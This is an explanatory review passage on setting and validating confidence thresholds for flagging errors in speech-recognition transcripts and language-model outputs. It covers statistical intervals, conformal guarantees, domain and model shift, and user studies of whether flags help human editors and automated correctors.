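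Noise has a similar effect. *Identifying and Calibrating Overconfidence in Noisy Speech Recognition* reports how often Whisper gave a wrong token a confidence of at least 0.7, so that a threshold of 0.7 would miss the error. These tokens made up 5.0% of all tokens when the speech was 5 to 10 decibels louder than the noise, and 11.1% when the noise was 5 to 18 decibels louder than the speech. Part of the increase reflects the larger number of errors, but the scores also separated errors from correct tokens less well, with the equal error rate rising from about 25% in the quietest conditions to 28.8%. Lowering the scores of tokens that looked overconfident cut the 11.1% to 6.6% but barely changed the equal error rate, which suggests that it mostly had the same effect as raising the threshold.

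### How many labelled errors are enough

A 500-word sample of the transcript would contain about 25 errors. If the threshold flags 15 of them, the estimated TNR is 0.60, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.41 to 0.77. The threshold would flag about 39 words in total in the same sample, so the estimated NPV is 15/39, or 0.38, with an interval from 0.25 to 0.54.

These are Wilson intervals. For an observed rate *p* in *n* cases, the limits are

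$$\frac{p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}+\frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\frac{z^2}{n}}$$

with *z* = 1.96 for 95% confidence. For TNR, *n* is the number of errors, and for NPV it is the number of flags. Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2017), in *How to Learn a Model Checker*, use this interval for neural networks that predict whether a machine will reach an unsafe state, because it is more reliable near 0 and 1 than the usual normal approximation. If ten flags out of ten are right, the normal approximation gives an interval from 1 to 1, while Wilson's goes down to 0.72. Their "false negative rate" divides the missed unsafe states by all the test cases, so a low value does not imply that the network catches most of them.

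Lovell, Capra and colleagues (2022) point out in *Never Mind the Metrics* that estimates for a rare class stay uncertain even when the test set is large overall. The next table shows roughly how much labelling it takes to estimate a TNR near 0.60.

| 95% margin on TNR | Labelled errors | Words to label if 5% are wrong | Words to label if 1% are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| ±0.20 | 23 | 460 | 2,300 |
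| ±0.10 | 92 | 1,840 | 9,200 |
| ±0.05 | 369 | 7,380 | 36,900 |
| ±0.02 | 2,305 | 46,100 | 230,500 |

Measuring NPV takes much less labeling, since people need to label only the flagged words. Estimating an NPV of 0.39 to within ±0.05 takes about 365 flagged words. All these figures are calculated as if words were independent, but errors in the same recording tend to be related, so calculating the margins by resampling whole recordings is safer.

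Estimating TNR requires checking some unflagged words as well as the flagged ones, which editors check anyway. At a threshold of 0.7, 300 errors are flagged and 200 are not, so an estimate from the flagged words alone would give a TNR of 1. Adding a few unflagged words to the count hardly helps unless each gets the right weight. Suppose the editors also check one unflagged word in 50, about 184 words, and find 4 errors. Pooling the counts gives a TNR of 300/304, or 0.99. But each of the 4 errors represents 50 errors among the unflagged words, so the correct estimate is 300/(300 + 200), or 0.60. This estimate is still imprecise, because finding 4 errors is compatible with about 55 to 510 missed errors, and therefore with a TNR from 0.37 to 0.85.

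### How picking the best threshold flatters it

The threshold that performs best on a sample does so partly by chance. In the transcript, a word scoring below 0.3 has an 80% chance of being wrong. If the lowest-scoring word in the sample is wrong, a threshold that flags only that word has an observed NPV of 1, so a search for the highest observed NPV will usually reach that value.

Vemuri and Srebro give a similar warning about choosing a threshold by accuracy. In a simulation with 10,000 items and a weak score, the threshold with the highest accuracy on the sample left only one item on one side, too few for a useful estimate of that side's predictive value.

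Choosing the best of several confidence scores on the same sample also makes performance look better than it is. Suppose five unrelated scores each catch 60% of errors at the permitted false-flag rate. On average, the best of the five will appear to catch about 71% in a sample with 25 errors, and 62% or 63% in a sample with 500. Neighbouring thresholds on one score share most of their flags, so choosing among them usually causes less bias.

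The standard remedy is to choose the threshold on one set of labelled recordings and measure NPV and TNR on another. A Wilson interval from the second set is then valid for new outputs, provided that they resemble that set and nobody tries another threshold after seeing the result. Splitting the recordings leaves fewer errors in each set. A threshold that suits a whole collection may also be wrong for individual recordings. Kuhn and colleagues found that the best threshold varied widely between transcripts.

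### When the domain changes

*Reconsidering LLM Uncertainty Estimation Methods in the Wild* (Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues, 2025) has the most direct test of whether thresholds hold on new data. It covers 19 ways of scoring the uncertainty of a language model's answers. For every target TNR from 0 to 1, the researchers set a threshold on 500 labelled questions, applied it to 1,000 others, and measured the difference between the actual TNR and the target. Flagging every answer would give an average difference of 0.5.

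In the main experiment, the test questions came from TriviaQA, a set of quiz questions. The thresholds came from TriviaQA, NaturalQA (another set of factual questions) or GSM8K (a set of mathematics problems). The table shows the average miss for five of the methods with Llama 3.

| Method | Set on TriviaQA | Set on NaturalQA | Set on GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average token log probability | 0.030 | 0.093 | 0.103 |
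| Semantic entropy (disagreement in meaning between repeated answers) | 0.035 | 0.065 | 0.073 |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.035 | 0.087 | 0.255 |
| INSIDE (the model's internal states) | 0.040 | 0.096 | 0.295 |
| Confidence stated by the model | 0.172 | 0.182 | 0.280 |

Bakman and colleagues say that most methods miss the target by less than 0.05 when the threshold is chosen on the same kind of questions. That is true of 17 of the 19 methods with Llama, but only one of the 16 with GPT-4o-mini. For several methods with GPT-4o-mini, thresholds chosen on NaturalQA missed by less on TriviaQA than thresholds chosen on TriviaQA itself. The likely reason is that GPT-4o-mini made few mistakes on the quiz questions. With samples of this size, chance alone produces an average miss of about 0.03 if a model gets 30% of the questions wrong, and the miss grows as errors become rarer.

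Only four of the 19 methods stayed below 0.10 throughout this experiment. With the others, a user who chose a threshold for a TNR of 0.80 could easily get 0.65 on new data. Bakman and colleagues report similar results with GSM8K as the test set, but they don't report NPV.

Sometimes a score still works within each domain, but its scale differs between domains. *What do Geometric Hallucination Detection Metrics Actually Measure?* (2026) examines two scores based on a model's internal states. Both separated right from wrong answers well within nearly every domain, but their ROC areas fell to 0.57 and 0.60 when the domains were pooled, because a right answer in one domain can get the same score as a wrong answer in another. The rescaling that the paper proposes would help, as would a separate threshold for each domain, though each threshold would need labelled errors from its own domain.

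### When the model changes

Moving a detector to another model can reduce its performance more than moving it to new questions. *CHORD* (2026) reports that ordinary trained detectors of false statements were near chance on language models from a family they had not trained on. When only the benchmark changed, their ROC areas were between 0.64 and 0.68. Choosing a new threshold would not make a near-chance detector useful.

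A threshold can also stop holding when a model is updated to its next version. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) studied language models that grade research proposals, where a pass mark serves as the threshold. They kept the proposals and instructions the same and changed only the version of the judge.

| Judge | Average change on the main pool (standard deviations) | Change in the top 30% of proposals |
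|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | 0.33 more lenient | 37% |
| Gemma 3 to 4 | 0.11 stricter (could be chance) | 39% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 to 3.2 | 0.45 more lenient | 59% |

Some of the turnover in the top 30% is noise, because even the same version does not always give a proposal the same score. The average is especially misleading for the Mistral update, after which 93% of the proposals got the same score. No pass mark could separate those proposals, although the new version still wrote a specific assessment of each one. Zhang and Yang recommend recalibrating when scores have only moved up or down, rescoring everything when the order has changed, and not using the new judge when its scores have bunched together. They say it takes about 200 calls on selected examples to tell these cases apart. They set the cutoffs for this check after seeing much of their own data, and have since tried it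 on only two more pairs of models.

*LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), a study of essay grading, found that grading severity changed in all five version updates it examined. A standard measure of agreement between graders also changed clearly in four of them, improving in some and worsening in others. The models ran on a hosted service where the provider can change which model a name refers to, so users may not know that they need a new threshold.

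Security companies constantly retrain their detectors to keep up with new attacks, and the same threshold can give a different false-flag rate after each update. *Full-range Binary Classifier Calibration for Stable Model Updates in Production* (Berlin, 2026) rescales each release so that a given score always corresponds to the same false-flag rate. For example, 0.1% of harmless inputs always score 0.5 or higher. On card payments not used in the rescaling, the actual rates were within 2.3% of their targets for targets from 0.1% to 10%.

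Fixing the false-flag rate needs only correct outputs, which are plentiful. To get a target rate *p* right to within a fraction *r* of its value, Berlin uses the approximation

$$n \approx \frac{4}{r^2 p}$$

Estimating a false-flag rate of 5% to within a tenth of its value takes 8,000 correct words, and estimating a rate of 0.1% to within a quarter of its value takes 64,000. Even if the false-flag rate stays constant, NPV, the share of flags that are right, changes with how common errors are. Berlin's detector caught 83% of the frauds at a false-flag rate of 0.1%. With frauds at 0.17% of payments, about 59% of the flags would be right, and if fraud became half as common, about 42% would be.

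### What statistical guarantees cover

Some methods give a guarantee that accounts for the choice of threshold. The bounds by Vemuri and Srebro hold for all thresholds at once. If *m* of *n* outputs get a flag, then with probability at least 1 − *δ* the observed NPV differs from the true one by at most

$$\frac{1}{m}\sqrt{\frac{n\ln(4n/\delta)}{2}} + \frac{n}{2m}\sqrt{\frac{\pi}{2(n-1)}}$$

The bound holds if the labelled and new outputs are independent draws from the same source and the scores vary continuously. It holds for any detector, even if users look at the whole curve before choosing a threshold.

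The margin is wide when flags are rare. For the transcript with *δ* = 0.05, it is ±0.42 at a threshold of 0.7, where the observed NPV is 0.39. Narrowing it to ±0.10 would take about 205,000 labelled words. A Wilson interval for one threshold chosen in advance would have a margin of ±0.03. Vemuri and Srebro suggest choosing the threshold that maximises the smaller of the lower limits for PPV and NPV. Among the transcript's five thresholds, this rule selects 0.9, where the guaranteed NPV is only 0.04.

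Conformal risk control, from Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, gives a narrower promise that is easier to keep. It limits the average of any loss that can only fall as the method becomes more cautious. The share of errors missed is such a loss, since raising the threshold never misses more. If each labelled error counts as one case, the rule is to take the lowest threshold for which

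$$\frac{\text{errors missed} + 1}{\text{labelled errors} + 1} \le \text{permitted share}$$

The guarantee holds on average over the samples a user might have drawn, so a particular sample can still give a bad threshold. *Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) presents a method that limits how often this happens. For each candidate threshold, the method tests the hypothesis that the error rate is too high, and it keeps the thresholds for which that hypothesis is rejected. Here is what the methods require when a user has 25 labelled errors and wants a TNR of at least 0.80.

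| Method | Errors the threshold must catch in the sample | Chance that the true TNR is below 0.80 |
|---|---|---|
| Match the target on the sample | 20 of 25 | 62% |
| Conformal risk control | 21 of 25 | 42% |
| Learn then Test at 90% confidence | 23 of 25 | 10% |

A hospital would probably want the last row, although the threshold would have to be higher and produce many more false flags.

Conformal risk control in its original form does not work for NPV, because NPV can rise or fall as the threshold goes up. Its inventors show that the guarantee can then fail by almost any amount. Learn then Test works for NPV. In a twentieth of the transcript, a threshold of 0.5 would produce about 17 flags, of which 10 would be right. A detector with a true NPV of 0.5 would do at least that well 31% of the time, so the threshold would fail the test. On the full transcript, where 200 of 333 flags would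 be right, it would pass easily.

Testing many thresholds increases the risk that a bad one passes by chance. Users can require stronger evidence for each threshold, or test them in an order fixed beforehand and stop at the first failure. With NPV, an order that starts with a threshold producing only one flag will fail at the first test, because a single correct flag is almost no evidence of a high NPV. In an image classification example where the aim was to limit the error rate among accepted answers, Angelopoulos and colleagues excluded thresholds with fewer than 25 accepted answers. If several thresholds pass, users can pick the one with the highest TNR on the same data without weakening the guarantee.

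Two recent papers extend conformal risk control to losses that can both rise and fall as the threshold increases. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) applies it to selective classification and to the share of false discoveries, which is 1 − NPV when the discoveries are flags. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) shows that with *m* candidate thresholds and *n* labelled cases, the average loss exceeds its limit by an amount of order √(log *m* / *n*). Trying 1,000 thresholds instead of 10 increases this excess by less than a factor of two, and halving it takes four times as much labelled data.

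All of this assumes that the new outputs come from the same source as the labelled ones. The usual technical condition is exchangeability, which means that shuffling the labelled and new cases together would not change their joint probability. *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control* (2023) notes that practical settings may violate this condition, but published tests rarely use data that might violate it. For example, Angelopoulos and colleagues aimed to miss at most 10% of the pixels showing polyps in images of the gut, and missed 9.87% on average over 1,000 trials. Each trial split the same collection of images at random, which made the two parts exchangeable. The result therefore confirms the mathematics but does not show that a threshold would hold in another hospital.

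They also provide a bound for data that has changed, but it adds a penalty for every labelled case. With 500 cases that each differ from the new data by only 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, the penalties add up to 5, which makes the bound useless because the share it limits cannot exceed 1. Reweighting the labelled cases to resemble the new ones works better if the chance of an error for a given kind of input has stayed the same. Unlike a guarantee on NPV, a guarantee on TNR based only on labelled errors still holds when the share of errors changes, as long as the errors still get the same range of scores.

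### Auditing the outputs that nobody flagged

No guarantee covers every change, so users have to keep checking the threshold. They can monitor the share of words flagged without labeling any data, but that share can stay the same while the detector gets much worse. This could happen if a noisy new clinic doubled the transcript's error share to 10% and the new errors got such high confidence that TNR fell to 0.325.

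| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Words flagged | 775 | 775 |
| NPV | 0.39 | 0.42 |
| Errors missed | 200 | 675 |

An editor who saw only the flags would think the flags had improved slightly. But a random sample of 100 unflagged words would contain about seven errors instead of the usual two.

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends that people keep reviewing ordinary cases after deployment, along with flagged and borderline ones. It also recommends recalibrating whenever the domain or model changes, and storing the threshold and grader version with each sample so that people can trace a change in the rates to its cause.

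A random audit assumes only that the selection is random and the reviewers' labels are right. It detects problems slowly, and only after the damage has started. To have an 80% chance of noticing that the residual error rate has doubled from 2.2%, reviewers need to check roughly 450 unflagged words. In the transcript, sampling more heavily just above the threshold, where missed errors are most concentrated, and weighting each word accordingly would reduce the number of checks by about a quarter. Reviewers would still need to sample some of the most confident words, because errors like "Celebrex" can have high scores too.

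## Whether flagging helps people and programs fix errors

All the methods discussed so far for choosing a threshold assume that a well-chosen one produces flags that help someone correct the output. Kuhn and colleagues tested this with people correcting speech transcripts, and the flags made no measurable difference.

### Correcting a live transcript

They first tested the nine recognisers mentioned earlier on 90 three-minute English recordings, using the threshold with the highest F1 for errors in each transcript. The table shows averages over the transcripts.

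| Recogniser | Word error rate | Best threshold | Standard deviation of best threshold | NPV | TNR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 8% | 0.92 | 0.09 | 0.52 | 0.56 |
| AssemblyAI | 6% | 0.55 | 0.16 | 0.46 | 0.36 |
| Deepgram | 12% | 0.81 | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.59 |
| Google | 24% | 0.94 | 0.05 | 0.41 | 0.50 |
| IBM | 15% | 0.77 | 0.05 | 0.52 | 0.60 |
| Rev AI | 8% | 0.87 | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.64 |
| Speechmatics | 5% | 0.87 | 0.12 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
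| SpeechText.AI | 13% | 0.93 | 0.06 | 0.54 | 0.41 |
| Whisper | 8% | 0.70 | 0.22 | 0.48 | 0.54 |

Even with these ideal thresholds, about half of the flags were false and about half of the errors went unflagged. With Whisper, the best threshold could easily be 0.5 for one transcript and 0.9 for the next.

In the user study, 36 students and researchers corrected three German transcripts from Whisper, with word error rates of about 6%. They had to edit while the recording played and could not replay it. Each person used a different version of the editor for each transcript. The first version had no flags. The second used thresholds between 0.70 and 0.88 and underlined about 4% of the words with a wavy red line. The third used a threshold of 0.99 and underlined 13% to 21% of the words, so more than half of its flags must have been false.

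| | No flags | Balanced flags | Heavy flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reduction in word error rate | 47% | 48% | 45% |
| Odds ratio for changing flagged words | – | 2.64 | 1.31 (could be chance) |
| Correctness of the flags (1 to 7) | – | 3.6 | 2.9 |
| Usefulness of the flags (1 to 7) | – | 4.1 | 3.3 |

The differences in the first row could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.767). Participants also rated the three versions about equally efficient. Of the 16 people who commented on the flags, 10 found them irritating and 7 said that they ignored them after a while. The paper also reports which version people preferred, but its counts add up to 40, so it's unclear how opinion was divided among the 36 people.

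The study is small, but it rules out a large benefit. Recordings in this collection average 466 words, so a typical transcript would have about 28 errors and 19 balanced flags. If half of those flags were right, they would mark 9 errors, and people would have fixed about 4 of those without the flags. Perfect use of the flags would have added about 5 corrections and raised the reduction in errors from 47% to about 64%. The measured gain was 1 percentage point, with a margin of error of roughly 7 or 8 points, judging by the spread of the results. A modest benefit is possible, but people gained much less from the flags than they could have.

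The live setting may explain part of this. Someone who is typing while the speaker continues has little time to think about a red underline, and without replay they cannot listen to the underlined words again. Because the recording set the pace, the study also could not show whether flags save time. Kuhn and colleagues expect flags to be just as ineffective when people can work through a transcript repeatedly, but they did not test this. The study also used only three transcripts in one language, and the participants were not professional transcribers, so it is a narrow basis for a general conclusion.

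Low-confidence words are more often wrong, and perhaps more obviously wrong, so people might have changed them more often even without underlining. This weakens the odds ratio of 2.64 as evidence that balanced flags drew people's attention.

### Better flags for translators and programmers

An experiment with translators distinguishes between the two explanations. In *QE4PE*, Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues (2025) had 24 professionals correct machine translations of medical abstracts and social media posts from English into Italian or Dutch. Some saw no highlights, while others saw highlights based on a trained error detector, the translation model's own uncertainty, or edits by three other translators. In the last case, a passage was highlighted if at least two of the three had changed it.

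The researchers then checked how often people who saw no highlights had changed the same passages. In the Dutch group, people who saw the highlights made by translators were 4.3 times as likely to edit highlighted text as other text, and those who saw no highlights were still 2.6 times as likely to edit the same text. In the Italian group, the ratio was 4.6 with the highlights and 6.0 without them. Much of the association between flags and edits is therefore present even when people don't see the flags.

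No type of highlight, including those made by translators, made people consistently faster, and translators generally did not find any of them useful. This suggests that inaccurate confidence scores were not the only problem. Two thirds of the translators with highlights were slower on medical texts than when they later worked without them, and some took twice as long. Two thirds were faster with highlights on social media posts. Sarti and colleagues suggest that highlights in medical texts led to slow checks of terminology, whereas the problems in social media posts were quick to fix.

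Slow checks may be worth the time. The researchers had planted 13 serious errors in the translations, such as changed numbers and reversed statements, and translators with highlights edited 16% to 20% more of them, but most said the highlights had not helped them find errors they would have missed. Only three translators worked with each type of highlight in each language, so individual habits could explain some of these differences. Still, the planted errors are more like a wrong drug name than ordinary edits are, and they were so few that an average over all errors would hardly show an improvement in them.

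Whether a flag helps also depends on what it predicts. In *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough*, Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues (2023) asked 30 programmers to repair faulty code written by a language model, with ten minutes per task. Highlighting the tokens that the model had given a low probability did not help. A token can have a low probability without being wrong, for example when many names would suit a function. Highlights based on what other programmers had changed in the same code worked better. With these, people took 8.6 minutes on average, compared with 9.6 minutes with the probability highlights and 9.3 without highlights, although the difference between 8.6 and 9.3 could be due to chance. They also had to type less new code than without highlights.

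Those highlights came from nine people who had already repaired the same programs, so no tool could produce highlights this way for new code. Probabilities are also better suited to flagging errors in speech than in code, because there is usually only one right word. But a recogniser can still give similar probabilities to two spellings that an editor would accept equally, and flagging such a word wastes the editor's time even if it is scored as an error against the reference transcript.

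### Asking the speaker again

A flag can also prompt the system to get more information. Parashar and colleagues used flags to ask speakers to repeat a few words. Their detector estimates how many errors a repetition would fix, including words the recogniser left out. Following a version of the cost rule, the system interrupts when the expected benefit for a stretch of speech is large enough to justify it. It quotes the words on either side of the stretch and asks what came between them. The same recogniser transcribes the reply, and a language model uses it to rewrite only the flagged stretch.

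The measure of burden on speakers was the number of interruptions per minute plus 0.05 for every repeated word. The speakers' replies were simulated, using either speech synthesised from the correct text or audio from the microphone that the speaker wore during the original conversation.

| Recordings | Word error rate before | Burden per minute | Errors removed, synthesised replies | Errors removed, worn microphone | Errors removed without asking |
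|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMI (meetings) | 30% | 6 | 23% | 16% | 6% |
| CHiME-6 (dinner parties) | 64% | 7 | 18% | 13% | 5% |

The last column is for a language model that corrects the transcript using the recogniser's five best guesses. Asking removes more errors than this model does once the burden exceeds about 2 per minute.

A burden of 6 amounts to about five requests per minute, or one every 10 to 13 seconds of speech, if each request covers between one and six words. At 150 words per minute, the meetings would produce about 45 errors per minute, and the system would remove 7 to 10 of them, or about one and a half to two per request. That many interruptions might be worthwhile for someone dictating a prescription, but few people in a meeting would put up with them.

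In this setting, false flags mostly annoy the speaker. In some of the published examples, the speaker repeats words that were already transcribed correctly and the transcript stays the same. In others, the repetition introduces a mistake, as when "There something like that" becomes "There's something like that", which is better grammar but not what the person said. Sometimes the recogniser also transcribes the reply incorrectly. Parashar and colleagues warn that speakers whose accents the recogniser handles badly may be interrupted more often, but the study did not measure this.

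The system in *Proactive for Uncertainty* (Peng, Ma and colleagues, 2026) questions the speaker for up to three rounds, adapting each question to the likely cause of the error. If noise seems to have hidden a word, the system asks the speaker to repeat it. If the word seems unfamiliar to the recogniser, the system may ask for the spelling. A language model given the intended sentence simulated the user, and a speech synthesiser read out its replies.

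| Recordings | Word error rate before | Corrected without asking | After up to three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newspaper text read aloud | 4.23% | 3.78% | 3.77% |
| English with an Indian accent | 6.08% | 5.84% | 4.72% |
| Financial calls with added noise | 17.57% | 17.08% | 12.12% |

For the newspaper text, asking the speaker was no better than letting a language model choose among the recogniser's guesses, because knowledge of the language was enough to fix most of the remaining errors. In the noisy calls, the right words were often missing from all the guesses, so only the speaker could supply them.

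The simulation makes the gains look somewhat larger than they would be in use. When the synthesiser imitated the original speakers' accents, the error rate for Indian English fell only to 5.15%, so the improvement was about a third smaller. Asking can also fail even when the user is helpful. In one case the simulated user spelled out "dunzo", a slang word for finished, and the system still wrote "Zoe".

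Peng and colleagues allowed the language model to change only flagged words, so unflagged errors stayed in the text. In each run on Indian English, 266 recordings contained errors but no flags, and the error rate in those recordings hardly changed. A low TNR limits this kind of system, however good its questions are. The editors in the German study could still correct an unflagged error if they noticed it.

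### Letting a language model rewrite the transcript

Asking takes people's time, so developers often have a language model correct the transcript on its own. In *Confidence-Guided Error Correction for Disordered Speech Recognition*, Hernandez, Arias-Vergara and colleagues (2025) trained a Llama model to do this, using 130,000 pairs of recognised and correct sentences from people with Parkinson's disease. They tested it on new speakers with Parkinson's and on TORGO, a collection of speech from people with conditions such as cerebral palsy. The table gives word error rates.

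| Correction | Parkinson's, shared material | Parkinson's, individual material | TORGO |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.64% | 9.94% | 10.83% |
| Every utterance | 4.69% | 10.56% | 20.01% |
| Utterances with a low-confidence word | 4.55% | 9.87% | 10.73% |
| Utterances with low overall confidence | 8.08% | 9.94% | 10.73% |
| Every utterance, with word confidences in the prompt | 4.95% | 9.48% | 10.58% |

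Unrestricted correction nearly doubled the errors on TORGO. In one example, the recogniser correctly transcribed that a bear cub "teased" his papa, with a confidence of 0.99, but the model changed the word to "asked". The model that was also given the confidence scores did not change it.

On the shared material, however, unrestricted correction removed 70% of the errors. Many participants had read the same sentences, so the model had probably seen much of the correct text during training. Confidence scores added little there, and filtering by overall confidence blocked many useful corrections.

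The paper's headline 47% reduction in word error rate on TORGO compares the confidence prompts with unrestricted correction. Compared with no correction, the reduction is 2.3%. The confidence scores mainly prevented damage, and the filters may have done so by rarely letting the model make changes. Even this protection depended on how the researchers calculated the scores. They tried 12 versions and report the best. With some of the others, correction made the TORGO results worse, and when the transcripts came from Whisper, one version raised the error rate from 8.64% to 15.40%. The researchers also chose the filter thresholds using results on the test data, so the benefit for a new user will probably be somewhat smaller.

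Giving the model the audio is a more direct way to prevent damage. *Text-Only LLM Correctors Break Correct Transcripts* (Kudryavtsev, Borodin and colleagues, 2026) compared corrections by Gemini 2.5 Flash with and without the audio. The study did not use confidence flags, so the model could change any word. It introduced errors into 13% to 32% of its own fully correct transcripts without the audio, depending on the dataset, and into 1% to 3% with it.

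They split the change in word error rate into three parts:

$$\text{reduction in WER} = \frac{\text{words repaired} - \text{words damaged} + \text{insertions removed}}{\text{words in the reference}}$$

where the last term is the net number of extra words removed. When Gemini corrected its own transcripts, the audio reduced both repairs and damage. When it corrected another recogniser's output, the audio reduced damage and increased repairs. On medical dictation, for example, repairs rose from 2.06% to 3.31% of the words. Kudryavtsev and colleagues suggest that Gemini had already used the audio to write its own transcript, so hearing it again added little, whereas for the other recogniser's output it was new evidence. This is plausible but unproven. The instructions also differed between the two conditions, and a second model, Voxtral, did not show the same pattern.

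Word error rate can miss the most dangerous changes. In one medical example, the recogniser wrote "oxyconosol" for oxiconazole, an antifungal drug. Without the audio, Gemini changed this to "oxycontin", an opioid painkiller. Both versions count as one wrong word, but an editor would probably question "oxyconosol" and might well accept "oxycontin". With the audio, Gemini got the name right.

### How many false flags a corrector can tolerate

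Repair and damage rates show which threshold suits a given corrector. Let *ρ* be the share of flagged errors that the corrector repairs and *δ* the share of falsely flagged words that it breaks. Adding more flags reduces the number of errors as long as

$$\text{share of the added flags that are right} > \frac{\delta}{\rho+\delta}$$

The cost rule applies here too, with measured rates in place of judgments about costs. Suppose a program repairs 40% of the flagged errors in the 10,000-word transcript and breaks either 10% or 1% of the correct words it is allowed to change, with the same rates at every confidence level. The table shows the net number of errors removed in each case.

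| Threshold | Errors flagged | Correct words flagged | Net errors removed, 10% broken | Net errors removed, 1% broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 100 | 25 | 38 | 40 |
| 0.5 | 200 | 133 | 67 | 79 |
| 0.7 | 300 | 475 | **73** | 115 |
| 0.9 | 400 | 1,425 | 18 | 146 |
| 0.97 | 450 | 2,850 | −105 | **152** |
| Flag everything | 500 | 9,500 | −750 | 105 |

The careless program does best at a threshold of 0.7, and letting it change any word, flagged or not, would raise errors from 500 to 1,250. The careful program does best at 0.97, where only 14% of the flagged words are errors. Giving a program the audio may therefore justify a much lower NPV, if it reduces damage as much as it did for Gemini.

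When people make the corrections, *ρ* should count only the errors they fix because of the flag. The editors of the German transcripts removed nearly half of the errors without any flags, and they heard the same audio either way, so a flag only showed them where to look. False flags probably led them to introduce few new errors, but checking them took time away from listening. A speaker who repeats a word that noise had hidden gives the system new information, so even a fairly unreliable flag can be worthwhile.

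The medical editors whom Wang and colleagues had in mind fall somewhere in between, since they could replay a flagged word to hear it clearly. None of these experiments tested that situation. The translators came closest, because they could reread the English source at any time. Highlights helped them with the planted errors but did not make them faster.
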